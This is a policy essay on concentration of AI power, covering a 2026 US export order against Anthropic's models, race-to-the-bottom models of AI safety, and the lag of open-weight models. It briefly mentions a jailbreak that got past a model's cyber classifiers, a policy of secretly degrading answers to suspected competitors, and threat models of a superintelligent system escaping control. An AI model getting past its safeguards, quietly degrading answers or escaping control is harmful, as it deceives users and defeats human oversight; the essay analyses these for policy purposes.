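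These safeguards do not require a developer to publish weights, since several institutions could use a system under supervision while the weights stayed on the developer's computers. Their weakness is that the people they restrain would often be the ones who have to adopt them. Company heads would have to approve security measures against themselves, and presidents would have to accept limits on their own command of military AI.

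### Market power, political influence and force

Discussions of concentrated AI often treat three kinds of power as one. Market power lets a company set prices, choose its customers and shut out rivals. Political influence lets it shape the rules it has to follow. Someone who seizes power can ignore the rules, because the courts and police can no longer enforce them.

There is good evidence of market power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski complains that researchers increasingly need permission from a few companies to work on the most advanced AI. He cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when a customer appeared to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

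AI companies also have political influence. In spring 2026 the Trump administration planned a 90-day period for the government to test the cybersecurity of new frontier models. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, the president dropped that plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days for testing and ruled out mandatory licensing.

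Neither case shows that a company could defy a government. Standard Oil once controlled about 90% of American oil refining and had many political allies, but when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, the company obeyed. Evidence that an AI company could seize power would have to be different, such as proof of secret control over military systems, and none has come to light. The argument for that danger depends on what future systems might be able to do.

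### What laboratories keep for themselves

Leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, as OpenAI did with its July 2025 mathematics model. Since then, developers have also begun to sell a restricted version of a model while keeping a less restricted one for themselves and chosen partners.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put a model on general sale but reserved some of its most dangerous skills for a small group of partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, and the partners' version, Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that screen requests and block those that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos, which Anthropic gave the partners for defensive work, has fewer safeguards. The company describes Mythos as better at finding and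 exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Such an advantage currently lasts for months. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that government evaluators compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with an Anthropic model that was about six months older and found them about equal overall. In July, Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so an unreleased model could have a longer lead. Several leading companies also have models of similar ability, so each is far from having a system nobody else has, which is the situation the first-mover argument describes.

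### Giving control to a body that already has an army

One objection to replacing dangerous private control with government control is that it moves the concentrated power to an institution that already commands soldiers and police. A company with superintelligence would still have to build or take over weapons, while a president has them from the start. A president who could also decide what every AI company may release, and to whom, would have several of the advantages that Davidson and his co-authors want to keep apart.

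Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration shows how a company and a government might clash over the use of a powerful model. The company had a contract with the Pentagon but refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Anthropic sued, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation.

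### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable and Mythos came out, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer that night. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the government reportedly allowed as little as 90 minutes to comply.

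Lutnick did not explain the specific danger in the letter, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials gave their reasons elsewhere. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). Fable had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

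David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official gave a similar account and blamed the export control order on Anthropic's response to the government's concerns.

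Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. When it later tested this, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts supported it, including more than 100 cybersecurity leaders who made a similar point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that the government's response was out of proportion to Amazon's findings and that defenders need AI to do this kind of work. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

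Some critics saw the order as revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, points out that Anthropic had told the government about Fable several times before the launch, and that officials had not objected. She also asks why a model too dangerous for Canadians would be safe for Americans. The government placed no similar controls on comparable rival models. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order online as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

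Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute. The unequal treatment is hard to explain on security grounds alone, but it doesn't prove a motive. Officials who had just received an urgent warning about one model might have acted on that model first. They also lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if they had wanted to ruin the company.

### How access came back

The government relented in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations.

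Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. They negotiated in private, and the Atlantic Council notes that the next company in Anthropic's position has no clear guidance to follow.

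Another developer changed its plans at about the same time. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, on 26 June the company limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It limited the launch at the government's request, so officials did not need to issue a second order.

### What the order could and could not reach

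The order is strong evidence against premise 3 as a description of American companies in 2026. One letter made Anthropic withdraw its best product within hours, and the company came back with promises about future products as well. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at that month's G7 summit about the harm America could do if it could switch off other countries' AI overnight.

But the order controlled access by foreigners, and did not take the weights from Anthropic or stop its American staff from using them. For two weeks, it left one of the world's strongest models in use only inside the company that made it. The first-mover argument is mainly about this kind of private use. To prevent it, a government would have to know what a laboratory was running internally and be able to stop it. Officials learned of the problem in June because Anthropic had released Fable and Amazon had tested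 it. They would have had no such warning about a model the company had never announced.

Anthropic also obeyed the June order because it had a lot to lose, including its customers and a planned stock market listing. In 2015, Scott Alexander worried about a company whose AI could defeat the military before the government responded. We can't infer from Anthropic's compliance how such a company would behave.

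### The missing procedure

The Commerce Department issued the June order under its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. It had often used this power to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

It is unclear whether the law allowed the order. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein finds this a plausible basis for controlling weights. But Fable's customers received only the model's answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch, since the department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a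 technology does not count as one. The department could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the ban applied to citizens of every foreign country.

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judges the order by three standards: rules should be public, people should know them before they act, and officials should have clear authority to act. He thinks the order failed the first two and probably the third. The government did not announce it, and developers could not have known beforehand which jailbreaks would be serious enough to shut down a product. He adds that officials should treat similar cases alike, which would have meant sending letters to other laboratories too.

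The order also contradicted the administration's policy, since Trump had rejected mandatory licensing ten days earlier. The R Street Institute warns that any later administration can now use the same method against a company it dislikes. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models as of 13 October.

### Whether law can bind the government

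Supporters of regulation can reply that governments, unlike companies, work under rules that other people enforce. A government needs legal authority to give a company an order, and the company can challenge that authority in court. Legislators can change the law or cut funding, and voters can remove the people in charge. The constitutional right to free speech restrains American officials but not private companies. The customers whose answers Anthropic might have secretly worsened did complain, but they had no comparable right to an explanation or a hearing.

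The Pentagon case gives the reply some support. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a judge in California found the supply chain designation to be unlawful retaliation. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing it. But the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that one by two votes to one. It remains in force for defence contractors, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic lost the second case, but it got a published decision with reasons and can seek further review, neither of which it got from the Commerce Department in June.

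But courts are slow. The California ruling came about half a year after the dispute began, while the June order caused harm in one evening. A firm called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the controls were gone a week later.

Anthropic, Frazier and the Atlantic Council all want Congress to write a proper procedure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law could require officials to publish their criteria, show the company their evidence and apply the same test to rival models. Brown thinks it naive to expect neutral criteria, because a president with power to block models will be tempted to use it for political ends. That is a good reason to limit the power and allow quick appeals. The temptation exists even without a new law, since the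 administration acted in June without one.

The harder problem is that court rulings also need people to carry them out. A president whose AI systems had replaced most soldiers and officials could ignore a judge more safely than any president can today, unless those systems would refuse unlawful orders, so Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build in such refusals. But the appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the supply chain risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer that builds in refusals to guard against a coup could lose its military contracts on the same grounds.

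## How open release changes the race between developers

Supporters of open release hope to avoid these problems by making sure nobody is the sole holder of a superintelligent system. But a developer that publishes its work also changes the race to build one, and may affect how careful the winner is.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is the main analysis of this effect. He mostly uses "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and ideas promptly during the research, not releasing the weights of a finished model. He separates the control problem, which is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who command it to use it for the common good. He thinks openness helps with part of the political problem and probably makes the control problem worse.

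### Why sharing tightens the race

Developers get ahead through better algorithms, better code, more data or more computing power. If everybody has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in data and computing power, so more developers will be close to the front. Any one developer is then less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom accepts this part of Musk's 2015 argument.

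In a close race, a developer that pauses is also more likely to lose its lead. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to design, install and test its controls, because some of that work can't begin until the rest of the system exists. With a nine-month lead, it can do the work and still finish three months ahead, but if its lead is only two months, a rival that skips the work will overtake it before it finishes. The developers could all agree to wait, but agreement gets harder as their number grows, and a large group will probably include at least one that goes ahead anyway.

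The leader may also have to accept a weaker system for the sake of safety. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version while it looked for better controls, or while governments negotiated a ban on the unsafe one. In a close race, a competitor using the unsafe version would overtake it.

Leading developers can still pause briefly. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez writes that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But she points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This is the pressure Bostrom described.

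How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing depends on what its followers do in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. It puts them six to seven months behind American developers, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, data and research. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. The estimate is rough because evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce. If the estimate is right, a closed leader can pause for longer without losing its lead than Bostrom's example suggests. An open leader would start its pause with a smaller lead, because it has already given its followers what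 they need.

### Who gains when everybody has the code

Bostrom argues that the effect of openness on the race depends on what developers still lack when superintelligence is close. If they lack only hardware, everyone knows how to build the system and whoever has the most chips builds it first. People with money can buy chips, and governments can control some of the supply, so openness would favour the already rich and powerful. Some people might prefer that to rule by whichever laboratory happened to make the crucial discovery.

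If chips are plentiful and one last idea is the bottleneck, openness favours small groups. Bostrom gives a simple model in which researchers find each key idea independently, at a fixed rate. If the rate is 0.01 per researcher per year and the work lasts ten years, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any particular idea, and a team of ten has a 63% chance.

Suppose a system needs three such ideas and nobody shares anything. The team has about a 25% chance of finding all three and the lone researcher has less than a 0.1% chance, so the team is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two of the ideas, the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed, and ten people working separately would together have the same chance as the team of ten. If the last idea set off an intelligence explosion, openness would have made it more likely that a handful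 of people gained control of the future, which is the outcome supporters of openness want to prevent.

Hardware looks like the tighter limit in 2026. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. A surprising new algorithm could still change this.

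### Why many AIs might not protect anyone

In 2015 Altman expected many AIs to work together against the occasional bad actor. Bostrom doubts that numbers alone would protect people. Many competing AIs would not necessarily act in human interests, just as competition among many humans did little for the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Systems built from the same public code may all have the same flaw and fail together. They may also interact in unexpected ways, as even very simple trading programs did in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

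In the hopeful version of the idea, AIs with different goals compete to serve people, much as companies compete for customers. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, Bostrom suggests, people might live like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a strong power and hope it won. Altman's version of openness may therefore need a regulator as much as a closed system does.

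Bostrom also distinguishes rule by a small group from a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world federation, so someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton. Openness makes both less likely, and Bostrom thinks losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic.

His reason is that some future technology may make attack much cheaper than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the natural world, and protection remained extremely expensive, one of many independent actors would eventually release it, perhaps by accident. He also worries about digital minds that can suffer. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until each earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that protected the welfare of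 these minds would lose business to countries that did not.

This may not persuade people who mainly fear tyranny, because capturing a world authority would also give a tyrant more power than capturing any other institution. Bostrom's preference for coordination depends on finding a way to make that authority accountable to others.

### What to share, and when

Bostrom tentatively judges that, if the aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, the tighter race counts against sharing code and scientific results near its end. The answer may change for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because openness might bring the benefits while some of those people are still alive. It would also spread the benefits more widely, and a person gains far more from getting a small share of an enormous future instead of nothing than from turning a small share into a large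 one.

He still favours openness about goals and plans, and adds that developers should share safety techniques. Outsiders can help particularly with safety, because a developer quickly finds out when its system is less capable than it hoped but can believe for a long time that an unsafe system is safe.

A laboratory could publish its early research, which would spread anyway, and stop publishing later, roughly as OpenAI did. But rivals who know that a laboratory can stop sharing have little reason to trust its promise to share the final benefits. That trust would have been one of the best reasons for openness, because competitors who expected a share even after losing would have less reason to rush.

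Gold (2026), a software engineer, proposes a law in *An open letter to Dario* that would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, and argues that this would slow the race. It might do so because, as Bostrom's paper suggests, a company that can't profit from having a model to itself may spend less on building the next one. Bostrom doesn't reach a conclusion about the net effect, since sharing also saves researchers from repeating one another's work. Gold's law would exempt internal models, so it would also give companies a new reason to keep their best systems private.

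### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose. Each of n teams has a random ability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

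A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take first the case in which no team knows anybody's ability, even its own. The model's creators think this is close to real AI research, where groups know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

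- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains s·e·ε/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(e·n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

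Let µ = 1 and e = 0.5. With two teams, s is 1 and there is no risk. With five teams, s falls to 0.4, and the winner causes a disaster 60% of the time. The formulas for teams that know their own ability, or everybody's, give the other columns of this table:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own ability | Risk if all know everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
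| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in the model, and more teams usually do too. More information also raises it, which was an unexpected result. A team that knows it is weak takes big risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. As in Bostrom's six-month example, a longer lead allows more safety. But if each team knows only its own ability and abilities vary widely, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

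Open publication would probably change several of these quantities at once. It brings in more teams and makes their abilities more alike, which means a smaller µ. With five teams that know nothing and an enmity e of 0.5, halving µ raises the risk from 60% to 80%. Teams also learn more about their rivals. But if publication convinces them that everyone will share the benefits, e falls. In the simplest case the risk depends on e multiplied by n, so doubling the number of teams doesn't raise the risk if enmity halves at the same time.

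Nobody has measured µ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. The result assumes that the first team wins outright, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no government or treaty can intervene. If customers preferred safer systems, a careful team might not fall behind. The value of coming first matters most. If losers can catch up within months, a rival's success does them little harm and e is low. Anyone who believes that the first possessor will rule everyone else should expect e to be high, and should worry more than others about a crowded race.

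### Whether a race for supremacy defeats itself

Governments may also race. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind such proposals, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. It argues that these assumptions imply governments should not race.

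A country that sees its rival about to build superintelligence may face a threat to its existence, because the rival might use it to destroy the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The country could bomb or hack the rival's data centres before the work was finished. If the rival's security were poor, the country could also steal the research and keep up. Perfect security would prevent this theft, which could provoke an attack.

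A country that got through this would still have to control the system it had built. A system able to defeat every other military would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to develop controls. If the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

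Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their example of a trust dilemma gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other side 0 according to their description of the game, but the paper's table swaps those numbers.

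With these payoffs, a country does not need to be certain that its rival will hold back. Let p be the probability that it will. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even imperfect inspections could provide enough assurance. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to exceed one half, and if it were worth less than 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

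The argument therefore depends on how dangerous leaders believe the race to be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race. A treaty helps only if it lowers the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%.

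Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect cheating because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They add that better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many sites, would make cheating easier to hide. Open publication would give those improvements to every country, including any that meant to cheat.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a petition by employees of leading AI companies, describes a similar trap. According to the petition, AI progress may soon accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and society may need to buy time. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers want the US government to help develop those tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down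 now.

The petition had 1,171 signatures at one early count and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a tally from the first evening, in which signers made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees did not sign, but many of the most senior researchers did. Mowshowitz thinks the mild wording made this possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the petition plays down the danger of human extinction and suggests that ordinary security measures could handle it.

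Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, which differs from how Katzke and Futerman describe the position of states. For companies, the prisoner's dilemma may well be the better description. A company that keeps going while its rivals pause can take their customers, investors and best researchers, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. If companies do face a prisoner's dilemma, they need someone to enforce an agreement as well as check compliance, which would explain why their staff turned to a government.

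In September Amodei went further than the petition. Gold reports that he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors, and that Altman agreed within hours. But Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean or how it would work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company disclose how it divides its computing power, let an independent auditor check the figures, and use no more than 15% of that power to make models more capable. The rest could serve customers or support safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to agree on a more lasting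 measure.

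## How much power released weights pass on

According to premise 4 of the first-mover argument, open release ends a developer's exclusive control of a superintelligent system, because others can then run it too. Nobody can test this with a superintelligence yet. But anyone can already download models that are nearly as good as the best commercial ones, and the results so far give some idea of how much power people gain from having the weights.

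### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each model's weights were released to the first day a closed model on public sale had scored at least as well. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

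| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

By this measure, a model's lag is smallest on the day of release and grows by one day each day, because a downloaded model does not improve on its own. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

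*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a similar result over a longer period, with an average lag of four months since January 2026 on the index of the research group Epoch AI. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The gap is wider for some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity and matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that two slightly older open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months before them. The institute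 had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the larger figure may be closer to how the models perform on new work. Zvi Mowshowitz suspected something similar of Kimi K3, guessing in *On Kimi K3*, before the weights came out, that the model was about six months behind overall, roughly twice Raschka's figure.

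It is not clear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated it at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla calculated that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in about a year. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

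### The models outsiders cannot test

All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a laboratory works with a new model for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it 64 days after it goes on sale. People who download the open-weight model are then about five months behind the laboratory, which by then probably has a better model.

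OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently gave outsiders a rare look at this hidden part of the gap. It reports the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text they have not seen before, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the graph shows a further gap between GPT-6.2, which customers can use, and the company's next internal model.

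Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a study of AI progress inside Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that abilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up. The acceleration is harder to see in public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

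If progress is that much faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. A follower six months behind now is missing as much progress as one who was a year behind at the old pace.

### What it takes to run a copy

These lags exist because most open-weight models come from developers that trail the leader. If the leader published the weights of its best model, the gap to that model would close the same day, though the people who downloaded it would still need hardware to run it.

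Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An AI chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold a little over an eighth of that, so storing one copy takes at least eight such chips. Running the model also requires working memory to keep track of the text it is processing.

The actual file is larger, at 1.56 terabytes. The chip rental company Hyperstack explains that in this format, each block of weights also shares a scaling number. If 32 weights share eight extra bits, as is standard, the total comes to about 1.49 terabytes, and some parts of the model use more than four bits per weight. Eight of the 192-gigabyte chips hold 1.536 terabytes, slightly too little for the file. *Kimi K3*, the guide to running the model in the free program vLLM, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, and for several machines to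 serve real traffic.

Kimi K3 needs a lot of memory even though most of the model is idle at any moment. It consists largely of 896 specialised parts called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each piece of text. But the selection keeps changing, so all 896 have to be in memory.

People with less hardware can use smaller models, which lag further behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware reports that in Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

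Suppose two owners have the same Kimi K3 weights, and running one copy takes eight suitable chips. The first owner has 1,000 chips and can run 125 copies, while the second has a million and can run 125,000. If each copy needs 16 chips, both numbers halve, but the second owner can still run a thousand times as many copies.

How much the number of copies matters depends on the work. A hospital that wants help with its records or a university that wants to study how the model behaves may need only a few, but someone who wants to automate an industry or run thousands of experiments in parallel needs many. An owner with more chips can try far more ideas at once, which is Bostrom's point about hardware as the bottleneck, though a thousand times as many copies will not do a thousand times as much research, because some steps have to wait for others.

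Few users will buy the chips themselves. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, observes in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* that people run these models in data centres rather than on their own devices. Renting capacity lowers the barrier, but only while spare chips are available. Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time soon after it announced Kimi K3, when demand exceeded its supply of chips. The supply is also unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

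### Using a model and building the next one

A download also leaves out most of what went into making the model. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The developer's staff know which experiments failed and are already working on the next model. Developers with many customers may also be able to train on how those customers react. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could use such feedback to pull ahead.

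Training a model takes far more computing power than running a few copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot needed 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the owner of 1,000 chips would need about 67 days to repeat the training. A million chips would need less than two hours if they could share the work perfectly. Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take 1,000 chips about two years. By then, the most advanced models would be several generations ahead. These figures cover only the training, and a developer also has to pay for the experiments that come before it.

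Scott Alexander now finds open models less frightening than he did in 2015, largely because training is expensive. He wrote in his Astral Codex Ten essay that people who download a model can "use it but not improve upon it". This limit also weakens the hope that release would put everyone on an equal footing.

People who download a model can train it further on their own examples, which can make it better at a particular job for a small fraction of the original cost, so "not improve upon it" is a little too strong. They still can't turn Kimi K3 into the model that Moonshot or Anthropic will release a year later.

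The distinction may also weaken as models get better at AI research. A model that could do the work of a leading laboratory's researchers would make up for much of the staff that its new owner lacked. Copies of it could work out methods that its developer had kept secret and prepare new training data. The new owner would then mainly lack chips, and the difference between 125 researchers and 125,000 would matter more than it does now. So Alexander's reassurance applies more to today's models than to the superintelligent ones in the first-mover argument.

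### Copying through questions and answers

A follower can shorten its lag through distillation, without waiting for the leader to release its weights. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to predict them like any other text. The answers are valuable because another company has already paid for the research behind them, but the follower learns only what they contain.

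The Trump administration accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, and Mowshowitz considers it clear that Moonshot distilled Claude, probably Fable, when it made Kimi K3. But he thinks distillation is far from a full explanation of the model's performance. Kimi K3 was the largest open model so far, which accounts for many of its gains, and a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, cited by Big Technology, also thinks distillation alone cannot explain the result. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about seven months further behind without American help, but this includes what they learn from American data and research, so it doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone.

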